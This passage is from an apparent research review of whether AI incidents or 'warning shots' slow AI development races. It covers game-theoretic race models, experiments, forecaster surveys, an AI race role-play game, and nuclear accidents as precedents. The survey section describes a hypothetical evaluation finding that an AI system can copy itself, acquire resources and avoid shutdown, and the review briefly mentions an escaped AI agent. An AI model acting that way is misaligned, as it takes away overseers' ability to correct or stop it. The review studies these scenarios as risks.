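Tan defends the pessimistic version by arguing that the RAND model describes competitors who haven't started racing, whereas the actual race is under way and each side assumes the other is accelerating. But a company may be unsure whether its rival will deploy. With D at 100 in the example above, a company prefers to wait if it thinks the chance that its rival will deploy is below 46%. With D at 200, that threshold rises to 79%. A more frightening disaster therefore makes a company willing to wait even when it is more suspicious of its rival, and D has no effect only if the company is certain that the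 rival will deploy.

This gives a formal version of Yudkowsky's fire alarm, since an incident that both companies see could change what they expect of each other.

### Stopping when the danger outweighs the gain

Competitors can keep improving a technology, sell what they have at each stage, and stop at any point, rather than making a single decision to deploy. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this kind of race between two companies in *Racing to Ruin*. Each company's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While the more advanced company keeps developing, a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits can occur with hazard rate h. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

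A company continues development as long as the proportional gain in profit from advancing exceeds the hazard rate. For example, if another month of development would raise all future profits by 3% and carries a 2% chance of wiping them out, the company should continue, but it should stop if an incident shows that the chance is really 4%.

Suppose the proportional gain after t years of development is 1/(1 + t), so each year adds proportionally less. With a constant hazard of 0.1 a year, the companies stop when 1/(1 + t) = 0.1, at t = 9. With a hazard of 0.2, they stop at t = 4. If an incident in the sixth year raised the perceived hazard from 0.1 to 0.2, both companies would stop immediately, because they would already have passed the new four-year stopping point.

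Because each company can see what the other does, competition doesn't make them go further. A company that stops in year nine knows that its rival will notice and have no reason to continue, since further progress is no longer worth the danger even against a competitor that has stopped. Competition does raise the stopping point when companies compete for market share. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company stops at about t = 1.0 if technology doesn't affect its share, but competition for share can extend the race as far as 3.5. Doubling the initial hazard lowers that limit to 1.7. An incident that raised the perceived hazard but also convinced companies that a small lead was decisive could leave the stopping point unchanged.

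These results conflict with Tan's less than the two papers' conclusions suggest. A higher hazard rate corresponds roughly to a lower p, which slows the race in both models. The slowdown in either model doesn't depend on companies caring about anyone else. The disaster deters Fudenberg and Koh's companies because it ends their own profits, so harm to the public doesn't affect when they stop.

### Danger that outlasts the race

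A hazardous model can remain dangerous after its developer stops work, for example if someone has stolen a copy or millions of people already use it. At the end of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider a hazard that depends on the most advanced technology anyone has reached and continues after everyone stops. In this version, a company that stops avoids adding to the danger but no longer escapes the danger that already exists.

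The stopping rule then compares the proportional gain with the hazard's growth divided by (r + h), where h is the hazard and r is the rate at which the company discounts future profits. Suppose r is 0.1, the hazard has reached 0.1, and another year of development would add 0.02 to it. The company stops when the gain falls to 0.02/0.2 = 0.1. If an incident reveals an extra background hazard of 0.2, the stopping level drops to 0.02/0.4 = 0.05, so a company that was about to stop carries on. A company that is likely to lose its future profits anyway has little reason to protect them, which Fudenberg and Koh call a "nothing left to lose" effect.

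The reversal depends on what people learn from the incident. If they learn that the hazard is three times as high as they thought and growing three times as fast, the stopping level becomes 0.06/0.4 = 0.15, and the company should stop sooner. The race lasts longer only when the incident shows that the existing danger is greater than people thought, but not that further development adds to it faster. This might happen if people discovered that existing models already help terrorists, but not if they discovered that each new generation is much more dangerous than the last.

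Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, also assume that danger continues during a pause, but they let safety research catch up. Capabilities can advance at any speed from zero to one, and safety advances at a fixed speed g between those limits. Danger exists only while capabilities are ahead of safety, and companies can resume after a pause. Companies can therefore "pace" development by advancing capabilities at speed g. In this model, a higher hazard again favours restraint.

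The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a constant rate that sums up how dangerous it is to race ahead of safety. Let a be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit and b the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. For companies that respond only to their current positions:

- Below (1 − g)(a − b), they can't sustain permanent joint pacing from level positions.
- Between that level and (1 − g)a, both racing and pacing are possible equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither company gains by changing its own strategy.
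- Above (1 − g)a, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing at full speed in all circumstances is not.

With a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. An incident that raised the effective hazard from 0.4 to 0.9 would make pacing possible but not guarantee it. If the hazard rose to 1.1, unconditional racing would no longer be an equilibrium. Raising g, the speed of safety research, from 0.5 to 0.9 would lower the cut-offs to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research also makes racing less dangerous, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that its net effect never makes pacing harder to sustain. Safety investment after an incident could therefore support restraint in capability investment, if the money speeds up the research.

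When safety is very far behind, companies prefer to race even under the strategy that normally leads to pacing, because a pause would have to last a long time and the danger would continue throughout. An incident that showed companies how far behind safety was could therefore discourage them from trying to catch up.

### Monitoring and trust

A company has less reason to stop if its rival won't find out. In a second version of the model in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let news of a stop arrive after a random delay. If the average delay is too long, there is an equilibrium in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain, even though both would stop if they could see each other. In their numerical example, this equilibrium exists once the average delay exceeds 15 units of time, and doubling the hazard raises that threshold to 35 units. A frightening incident can therefore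 partly make up for poor monitoring, because companies become willing to stop even if they must wait longer for their rival to respond.

Good monitoring creates a smaller problem. When news travels fast, each company wants to stop only after confirming that the other has stopped, so the race continues slightly longer than it would if both were perfectly informed.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider a rival that may be the type that never stops. Each company's trust is the chance it assigns to its rival being sensible instead. With too little trust, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. With moderate trust, companies may stop together or race forever, and with high trust two sensible companies are unlikely to race forever. An incident affects both how much trust they need and how much they have. With an average delay of two units and the same profit figures, stopping together becomes possible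 only when trust reaches about 9%. If the hazard doubles, 2% is enough. These figures are low because the example assumes an extreme hazard. But suppose the incident happened because the rival ignored obvious warnings, and the company's trust falls from 10% to 1%. That is below even the 2% threshold, so the only equilibrium left is to race.

Faster news doesn't always help when rivals have little trust in each other. If a company thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is sensible, cutting the average delay in news below 2.3 units makes stopping together impossible, because it becomes too tempting to keep racing until confirmation arrives. Stopping together becomes possible again only when the delay falls below about 0.6 units. In theory, a disclosure law passed after an incident could make matters worse if it shortened the delay to somewhere between those two values.

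Companies can also conceal progress by developing models internally long before they release them. In the pacing model of Fudenberg and Koh, if safety moves at half of full speed and rivals see each other's progress six months late, a company that secretly races at full speed gains three months of progress on its rival during that lag. At intermediate levels of danger, the companies can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough, while at high levels they can sustain it at any lag. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models would shorten the lag. An incident that leads companies to let such evaluators in might therefore slow a race even if it doesn't change anyone's estimate of the danger.

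### States, laggards and risk compensation

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model a race between two states for a decisive military or political advantage. Each state gains technical knowledge over time. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but also a higher risk of causing a disaster that harms both states. "Enmity" measures how bad losing the race is for a state, on a scale where a disaster counts as 1. Enmity is always below 1, so both states would rather lose than cause a disaster.

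An incident that makes a disaster seem worse lowers enmity on this scale, because defeat matters less by comparison. If a disaster seems twice as bad, an enmity of 0.6 becomes 0.3. Lower enmity never increases the risk of disaster in the model and often reduces it, so a larger D does encourage caution here. Unlike Tan's competitors, these states can choose a safer version or wait until they know more, and their own caution lowers the chance of a disaster.

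News about the probability of a disaster also strongly affects the race. In an example from Stafford and colleagues, one state has a lead and enmity is 0.3. If each use of the most powerful version of the technology carries a risk below about 17%, both states always use it. Above about 20%, neither deploys anything until the laggard catches up or one of them masters the technology completely, and if they draw level they use the weaker version. With these values, the overall chance of disaster is about 16% when the most powerful version carries a 15% risk, but about 4% when it carries a 25% risk. A warning shot that revealed the higher risk could therefore make the race much safer.

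Safety investment could then undo the gain. If engineers reduced the risk of the powerful version from 25% to 15%, both states would respond by using it (an effect called risk compensation), and the overall chance of disaster would rise from 4% to 16%. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes hold back small advances in weapons safety until they add up to a large one. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which major militaries have avoided deploying partly because they fear horrific mistakes. Modest safety improvements might remove that fear while leaving much of the danger.

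The problem is worst where enmity is low. Bitter rivals are more likely to be using their most powerful technology already, so making it safer reduces the risk without leading them to switch to something more powerful. The model therefore gives no general reason to oppose safety investment after an incident. But higher military safety spending could increase military capability spending, as armies buy systems they had considered too dangerous.

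Stafford and colleagues also find that a lagging state with little chance of winning usually gives up. But a laggard that hates the prospect of losing has a reason to gamble on its cruder technology if it might still work. The leader may then deploy early too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In this case, closing the gap lowers the overall risk, because the laggard can achieve the same performance more safely. When enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, the race becomes more dangerous as the gap closes.

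A rival's display of capability can therefore affect governments differently. In the paper's example, the United Kingdom would probably not cut corners to match a new American weapon, but Russia might. The effect also depends on how far behind a government believes it is. According to Fudenberg and Koh, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) studies how incomplete information about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety. Tan argues that reliable verification would calm a race as long as it showed that the rival was years away, because the leader could then take its time. If it showed that the rival was about to deploy, it could provoke the slower side into deploying an unsafe system first. An incident can reveal the same information by accident, because a government that investigates a rival's escaped AI agent learns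 how capable the agent is.

### Which assumptions fit companies and which fit states

The models differ most on what a competitor can achieve by waiting. Tan's result requires a rival that will deploy regardless, but AI executives have described their situation differently. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but doubted that anyone could enforce it. These are the answers we would expect from people in a coordination game. They are weak evidence, since executives give up nothing by promising to stop if everyone else does, but they fit the RAND model and *Racing to Ruin* better than a race in which each side assumes the other won't stop.

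The winner-takes-all assumption fits companies badly for now. Several sell competing models, and a company that releases second still finds customers. If the follower keeps a quarter of the prize, the threshold in Tan's example doubles from 12.5 to 25. States may have more to lose from coming second in a military race, but Tan only assumes that the leader in AGI would dominate the follower completely. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and gained no such control over the Soviet Union. The race depends on what governments believe, though, and an incident that made AI look like a decisive weapon would move them towards Tan's case even if they were wrong.

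Companies in the same country also answer to a government that can impose liability, require outside inspections and punish a company that breaks a joint pause. States have to rely on treaties and intelligence agencies, and military programmes are harder to observe than commercial products. The conditions for restraint after an incident (private penalties, quick detection and some trust) are therefore easier to create among domestic companies than among rival armed forces. If the models are right, civilian capability investment should respond more to a warning shot than military investment does, and companies that fear a foreign competitor should behave more like states.

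Some of the optimism also comes from how the researchers choose among equilibria. Stafford and colleagues report the least dangerous equilibrium when there are several. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that a company that stops can never start again, which rules out threats to resume. If stopping were reversible, such threats could lead companies to stop earlier or to race longer. A pause in AI development is usually reversible, so that model's predictions of when companies will stop are less certain for AI.

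All the models leave out how people form the beliefs their predictions depend on, including whether people treat an accident as evidence about p, D, V or the rival's character. Laboratory experiments can at least show whether people in a race respond to danger as these calculations imply.

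## Experiments, surveys and simulation exercises

Researchers cannot randomly assign accidents to AI companies and then compare the companies' budgets, so they have run experiments in which people race each other for small prizes, asked forecasters which events would change their minds, and held role-playing games about the arrival of advanced AI. These studies provide little evidence about the amounts invested, but they test some of the race models' assumptions about how people behave.

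### Two players and a £2 prize

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether danger makes competitors slow down. They recruited people online and paired them to play rival companies racing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so nobody could plan for the end. The player who had taken the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

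Players who had chosen unsafe development could lose all their earnings from the race, but only if they won or tied. The probability of this loss was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner who had chosen it in half the rounds would therefore face a 5%, 30% or 45% chance of losing everything earned in the race.

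Players mostly accepted the extra danger. Unsafe choices made up 64% of choices in the 10% group and 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered the comparison between 60% and 90% in advance, expecting more caution at 90%, but found no difference. At these average rates, a winner's chance of a setback is about 6% in the 10% group, 33% in the 60% group and 51% in the 90% group.

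Some unsafe play makes sense even at the highest risk. Against a rival who always plays safe, one unsafe move in a nine-round race is enough to win, and in the 90% group it carries only a 10% chance of a setback. A player who makes that one move can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 if both players always play safe and about 12 if the player is unsafe in every round against the same rival. The higher risk was therefore a reason to make fewer unsafe moves, though not to avoid them altogether. Players in the 90% group nevertheless made as many as those in the 60% group.

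The drop from 64% to 56% is less certain than it looks. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing how the other two had behaved. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The groups did not differ significantly in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

The rival's behaviour seemed to matter more. In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. For someone who had played safe in the previous round, a rival's unsafe move nearly doubled the odds of playing unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. In the model that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, the same change is only from 50% to 57% and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p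 = 0.057). That model accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the game, so the stronger result may partly reflect those differences rather than players responding to each other.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just played safe, the one further ahead was less likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result was significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Among players who had just made an unsafe move against a safe rival, the estimate points the other way, with leaders slightly more likely to do it again. People's choices among six gambles in a separate test did not predict unsafe play, so their general willingness to take risks apparently had little bearing on how they raced.

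Fernández Domingos and Han also built a simulation in which players imitate successful strategies, including two that copy the rival's last move. It reproduces the small gap between the groups, but it adds little independent support because they chose the strategies after seeing the data and the simulation fits best when players barely respond to differences in earnings.

If people do match a rival's risk-taking, an accident could make a race more reckless. Players in this experiment saw every move, but a real company may learn that a competitor has been cutting corners only from the same accident that alarms the public. Fudenberg and Koh's model of trust predicts that companies that reason perfectly would respond by taking more risks themselves, and the experiment is weak evidence that ordinary people would too.

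But the experiment contained no warning shot. Players knew the maximum risk from the start, and nothing happened during the game to change their estimate of it. The risk was also private, since a setback ruined only the winner. It therefore resembled the penalties that Tan thinks could slow a race, such as lawsuits and lost customers, rather than a shared catastrophe. The results are evidence that private penalties alone will not produce much restraint, although a company facing bankruptcy might be more careful than a volunteer who stands to lose a few pounds.

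Each player also took part in only one race, so the experiment can't show what people do after they gamble and escape a setback, which is the question that matters for near misses. A second race would have helped to show whether winners who escaped a setback in the first concluded that the gamble was dangerous or that it worked.

Players also had no budget. They couldn't pay for better safeguards or agree to stop, and even the most cautious choice moved them forward at two-thirds of full speed. A real company that wants to be careful can add a safety team while it keeps spending on capabilities, but players didn't have that option.

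### Which events would persuade a sceptic

An alarming event can also fail to change a budget because the people in charge don't think it is very informative. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a report for the Forecasting Research Institute, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 22 people in advance how much particular events would change their views. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The other eleven were specialists worried about AI.

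For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two groups read background material, debated online and met in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. By the end, both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, but the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 had risen only from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%.

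Participants also estimated how likely various events were to happen by 2030, and how high they would put the risk of catastrophe if each one did. The table gives the medians for some of these questions. If an event did not happen, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk stayed at about 0.1%, and the concerned group's was between 21% and 26%.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
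|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1.00% | 25% | 25% |
| Warning shot | 3% | 0.25% | 17% | 32% |
| Escalating warning shots, one version | 0.2% | 0.32% | 9% | 37% |
| Escalating warning shots, another version | 0.25% | 1.30% | 5% | 17% |
| Cyberattacks | 10% | 0.12% | 20% | 21% |
| Six-month pause | 3% | 0.09% | 5% | 9% |
| Reduction in AI investment | 5% | 0.05% | 12% | 10% |

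In the first event, an evaluation group such as METR, which tests whether advanced AI systems could be dangerous, finds that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. Sceptics said this finding would raise their estimate tenfold, while a warning shot would raise it by a factor of only 2.5. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to a real demonstration that confirmed them.

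These sceptics avoided the circular promise that Gwern criticised, because they had to give a number for a defined event, and someone can later check whether they stuck to it. The number is still only a forecast of their own reaction, and people may find reasons to discount the event when it happens.

The ranking of the events is also unreliable. "Escalating warning shots" meant two events with large and increasing numbers of deaths. One version of the question moved the sceptics to 0.32% and the other to 1.30%, higher than the finding on self-replication did. For the concerned group, one version raised the risk to 37% and the other lowered it to 17%. With eleven people in each group, a few people can shift the median a lot.

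More fundamentally, these figures can't measure how persuasive an event would be, because most participants apparently estimated the risk in a world where the event had happened, including any response to it. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 20%. After a deadly accident, she thinks it would be 40% if nobody responded, but she also sees an even chance of a strong response that would cut it to 5%. Her new estimate is 22.5%, barely higher than before, even though she has become much more worried about the technology.

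This happened in a mild form during the project. Six members of the concerned group lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they had done so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. If an AI company's executives reasoned the same way after an accident, they might feel freer to invest in capabilities because they expected regulators or other companies to deal with the danger.

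Some sceptics gave low estimates partly because they expected safety testing, security and restrictions to keep dangerous AI under control. How well society would respond was one of the main disagreements between the groups. Someone who expects a good response should find an accident more alarming if no response follows. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask about that combination, or about any other pair of events.

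For the same reason, the study can't give the most useful forecast here, the chance that AI investment falls after a warning shot. Separately, both groups thought a reduction in investment by 2030 was unlikely, at 5% and 12%. They also associated a reduction with much less danger, with the concerned group's estimate falling from about 26% to 10% and the sceptics' roughly halving.

Cyberattacks barely affected either group's estimate, although both groups thought them more likely than a warning shot. People who already expected AI-assisted hacking had little to learn from seeing more of it. This result fits Elmore's argument that prior beliefs determine the effect of an event. It is also uncomfortable for campaigners, because teaching people about a danger can mean they learn less from it when it arrives.

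Sceptics expected to learn most from other people. The median sceptic's risk estimate would move to 1.00% if superforecasters as a group changed their views on AI risk, and to 0.02% if they did not. For the concerned group, one of the most informative events was respected alignment researchers changing their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that participants would treat such a change more as a sign that their peers had seen surprising new evidence than as a reason to conform. An incident could therefore affect a board or a ministry indirectly, by convincing a few advisers whom the other members trust, even if most members thought little of it at first.

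None of this translates directly into investment. A sceptic who moves from 0.1% to 1% still considers a catastrophe very unlikely, but one sceptical participant said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought a small chance of mass death justified the same policy as a much larger one. People with similar estimates may therefore support very different budgets. The participants were also forecasters and specialists, whose reactions may not resemble those of investors or generals.

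### Playing out the race

Role-playing games come closer to an investment decision because players have to divide limited resources while rivals do the same. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies. In each turn, which represents about two years, a team takes up to two policy actions it invents and decides where to direct its AI research. It can keep either decision secret.

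The teams race towards "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Once a team has built such a system, it can deploy the system or wait, and a dice roll helps determine whether a deployed system is safe. In almost every session, the facilitator explicitly offered the choice to wait, but no team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns.

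The players knew about the danger. At least 39 of the 43 sessions included people working in or training for AI development or governance, and five sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. Because the players were playing roles, their choices may show what they believed a company would do rather than what they would do if they ran one.

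The game's rules may also have encouraged teams not to wait. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, when there were no later turns in which a team could benefit from having waited. In *Racing to Ruin*, companies stop because they want to protect future profits, and that motive disappears when a game is about to end.

Some players paused development earlier, before anyone had built the most advanced systems. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that this often prevented a catastrophe, although they consider an early pause perhaps less realistic. The contrast suggests that the timing of a warning shot matters. In Intelligence Rising, unlike in Fudenberg and Koh's example of diminishing gains, the largest gains come at the end, and the temptation to continue grows with the danger. If real AI development is more like the game, an early accident could lead to restraint,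 but the same accident would not if it happened just before the most advanced systems were built.

The game includes something like a series of small warning shots. As companies release more capable AI, they create "concerns", such as disinformation, which the players can act to reduce. Governments usually dealt with a concern only after it had appeared, and by then the companies had moved on to more advanced AI. Some government players were still working on misinformation and data rules when companies were close to automating much of the workforce. The incidents did lead to policy, but it rarely slowed the next advance.

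This gives some support to Soares's prediction that governments will respond poorly, since governments in the game could have done better within its rules but seldom did. However, the designers built the game so that companies would race ahead and create such problems unless governments acted in advance. They also made AI progress faster than they expected, to make players consider that possibility. The game therefore can't show how often real governments would face that situation.

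In some sessions of the game, governments took strong early action on safety and then turned to other goals. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that a real government that became complacent in this way might re-engage only after a warning shot. This is their conjecture, and they don't report a comparison of sessions with and without a warning shot.

In the game, companies' research choices come closest to data on capability and safety investment. Companies aiming for the most advanced AI spent most of their effort on basic research that brought it closer, while telling governments how important safety was. They tried to persuade governments to pay for safety research or to make every company share the cost. As they neared their goal, they rushed resources into the safety technologies they still lacked. Safety investment rose sharply at that point because the companies were preparing for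 deployment, not because they were showing restraint.

American government players often wanted the technology companies to develop autonomous weapons. Some companies refused at first, but in quite a few sessions they agreed in return for resources or favourable policy. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't trace these deals to any incident, so the deals show only that a government that wants military AI has ways to overcome a company's reluctance.

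Discovering a rival's progress could be more dangerous than an accident. In quite a few sessions, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI. In one example, China and the Chinese company Tencent learn through espionage or published research that Alphabet, Google's parent company, is close, and launch a cyber operation to halt the work or steal it. This is preemption through sabotage rather than faster development. In real budgets, it might appear as spending on cyber forces and espionage, which a study of AI investment could easily miss.

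Agreements to slow down were rare and fragile. When teams signed one, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one with substantial research capacity chose to cheat. This behaviour fits Tan's assumption that a rival will carry on regardless better than it fits Hassabis and Amodei's remarks at Davos. However, the players had only a few hours to build trust, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that the best outcomes depended on starting early and agreeing on serious verification.

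These findings rest on the recollections of three facilitators, who also designed the game and decided during play what the teams' actions achieved. They filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions and describe most patterns as "common" or "usual" without counting them. Most participants came from Europe and North America, so China's careful, consistent behavior in many sessions largely reflects Western ideas of how Beijing would behave.

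A modified version of the game could test the effect of a warning shot directly. Facilitators could give half the groups an accident on the third turn, then compare how teams in both halves divided their research between capabilities and safety. They could also vary who caused the accident, since a company that had harmed its own customers might react differently from a rival that had only read about it.

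## Civilian industries after accidents

Accidents in older industries such as nuclear power, medical scanners and self-driving cars left records that allow some comparison of investment before and after. The accidents were not randomly assigned, and each industry had other troubles at the time, so changes in investment may have had other causes.

An accident can change spending at the company involved (a firm-level effect) and total spending by everyone who makes the technology (an industry-level effect). The two can move in opposite directions. If a company whose product has injured someone cuts its budget by $1 billion, and rivals raise and spend an extra $3 billion to win its customers, total spending on the technology rises by $2 billion.

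*Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) cites a study which found that medical device recalls reduced innovation at the company responsible and increased it at competitors. It also cites evidence that the damage from a recall spreads to competitors more often when consumers were unsure how safe the competitors' products were. Companies selling a new technology should therefore be more exposed to competitors' accidents than companies selling an established one.

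### Three Mile Island and the missing orders

lc's forecast of restraint relies on the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. For this to work, the accident must have stopped Americans from building nuclear plants. Orders are the best test, because a utility (an electricity company) orders a reactor years before the reactor produces any power. The table groups yearly figures from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

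| Period | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Full-power licences issued | Operable reactors at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–74 | 129 | 16 | 38 | 55 |
| 1975–78 | 13 | 37 | 17 | 70 |
| 1979–82 | 0 | 48 | 10 | 78 |
| 1983–86 | 0 | 16 | 23 | 101 |
| 1987–90 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 112 |

US reactor orders had fallen sharply before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973, four in 1975 and two in 1978, so there were few new orders left for the accident to prevent. By the end of 1978, they had also cancelled 53 of the 124 reactors they would eventually cancel. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011) reports that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

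Koomey and Hultman blame the decline mainly on economics. American electricity demand had grown by about 7% a year since 1960, and utilities planned for this to continue, but growth fell to around 3% after the 1973 oil shock. Utilities normally aim for 15–20% more capacity than peak demand requires, but from 1975 to 1984 they had 30–41% more. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, which greatly raised the cost of plants that take years to build and earn nothing until they open. Builders had also started work on some reactors with only 10% of the design finished. A 1978 law opened the market to independent power producers, and investors began to bear the cost overruns that utilities had been passing on to customers.

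Utilities deferred about half of all nuclear projects in the second half of 1974 because of worsening finances and lower demand forecasts, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*.

Poberejsky and Gex (2024) disagree and argue that the accident halted the growth of the American reactor fleet and stifled innovation in nuclear physics. They start from an official goal of 1,000 plants by 2000. But utilities had ordered only 259 reactors in total by 1978 and had almost stopped ordering, so the goal was already out of reach. The fleet grew from 69 reactors at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990.

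That growth is a poor measure of new investment after the accident. The regulator licensed 49 reactors for full power between 1980 and 1990, but utilities had ordered them by the mid-1970s, so counting openings would wrongly suggest that the accident started a boom. Utilities also learned to run their reactors for more of the year. Nuclear electricity output tripled between 1980 and 2000, although utilities ordered no new reactors in that period.

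The accident had a greater effect on plants under construction. The regulator issued no operating licences in 1979. Cancellations rose from 37 in the four years before the accident to 48 in the four years that began with it. POWER's *THE BIG PICTURE* estimates that by 1983 utilities had spent about $10 billion on projects they then scrapped. Koomey and Hultman accept that new safety rules raised costs and caused delays. Reactors begun in 1973 and 1974 took the longest to build, possibly because they were far enough along in 1979 that changing them was expensive. But utilities with too much capacity, facing 20% interest rates, also had reasons to build slowly, and costs rose in France, Germany and Britain without a comparable accident.

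Nobody can know whether reactor orders would have recovered in the late 1980s, when interest rates were lower, if Three Mile Island had not happened. The accident could have prevented a revival, particularly since the industry had assured the public that nothing like it could happen. Koomey and Hultman think the other obstacles would have been enough to prevent one. On this evidence, the industry was not booming before the accident, so Three Mile Island is a poor precedent for an accident that stops a booming industry.

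### Chernobyl and the problem of timing

In April 1986, an explosion destroyed a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, releasing radioactive material for about nine days. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary draft by Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), examines 34 countries with a history of nuclear power. For each country, it compares the average yearly change in the number of operating reactors before and after Chernobyl. Some versions of the calculation adjust for national income or for the country's own long-run trend.

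After Chernobyl, the average country added between 0.3 and 0.7 fewer reactors a year, depending on the version of the estimate. Across 34 countries, that amounts to between 10 and 23 fewer reactors every year. The 15 countries that were democracies in 1985 added an average of 0.7 to 1.2 fewer reactors a year each, while the other 19 added between zero and 0.3 fewer.

Every country heard about Chernobyl, so there was no unexposed group to compare with. This calculation therefore counts anything else that changed in the mid-1980s, such as the outlook for electricity demand, as an effect of the accident. Comparing democracies with other countries helps a little, but the democracies had most of the world's reactors and may have had less reason to build more even without the accident.

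A more serious difficulty is that Makarin and colleagues count reactors when they start operating, and American reactors took at least five years to build. The number that opened in 1988 therefore mostly reflects decisions utilities made in the 1970s. American utilities placed their last order in 1978, so even without Chernobyl the fleet was bound to stop growing once they had finished the plants they still wanted. Makarin and colleagues write that growth in the United States fully stopped after the accident, but the Energy Information Administration counted 101 operable reactors at the end of 1986 and 112 at the end of 1990.

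The problem is even clearer in their estimate of how many reactors the world lost. They multiply the smallest estimate, 0.3, by 34 countries and 38 years and get 389. A separate extrapolation of the earlier American trend gives 173 missing reactors in the United States alone. This attributes the missing American plants to Chernobyl, although utilities had stopped ordering them eight years before the accident.

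An accident can still slow plant openings immediately if it delays construction already under way. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023) attributes the slowdown after Chernobyl to longer construction delays in democracies. The slowdown was also larger in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves, which could more easily do without nuclear power. World nuclear capacity kept rising, though more slowly (GZERO Media, 2026). In democracies, Chernobyl probably deepened a decline that had several other causes, as Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* also argues.

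Makarin and colleagues have better evidence on how public fear became policy, because there they can compare people with a stake in fossil fuels to people without one. In the United States, fossil fuel companies increased their campaign donations by about 40% relative to other companies in the 1986 election cycle, although this estimate is only weakly significant. Members of Congress who received more of this money were less likely to vote for nuclear power after Chernobyl, especially when the vote was close, but not before it. In Britain, members of parliament openly sponsored by coal miners' unions made about 0.13 more anti-nuclear speeches a month after the accident, relative to their colleagues, when the average for all members was only 0.02. Members sponsored by other unions showed no such increase.

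Some of the donations may have gone to politicians who were already changing their minds, but the pattern still fits Birkland's finding that interest groups try to expand an issue after a disaster. The British increase began in 1987, when a general election was approaching and newspapers had long since stopped covering the accident. An accident can therefore reduce investment long after most people have stopped paying attention, if a competing industry keeps invoking the accident.

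The accident also led to safety investment. Engineers studied and upgraded every Chernobyl-type reactor, and operators elsewhere improved their shutdown systems. But the slowdown in construction worked against these improvements. Electricity demand kept growing, so democracies ran old reactors past their planned retirement dates. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the average reactor in a democracy became almost four years older relative to reactors in other countries, and older plants have more incidents.

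### Fukushima and the return of nuclear power

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Governments reacted very differently. Germany closed about half of its nuclear plants. A study by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, cited by Makarin and colleagues, put the cost to society at €3–8 billion a year, mostly from air pollution as utilities burned more fossil fuel. China and Canada continued their nuclear programmes. According to *The Nuclear Renaissance* (2020), more than sixty reactors were under construction worldwide in the period after the accident, while opposition grew in many wealthy Western countries and several middle-income ones.

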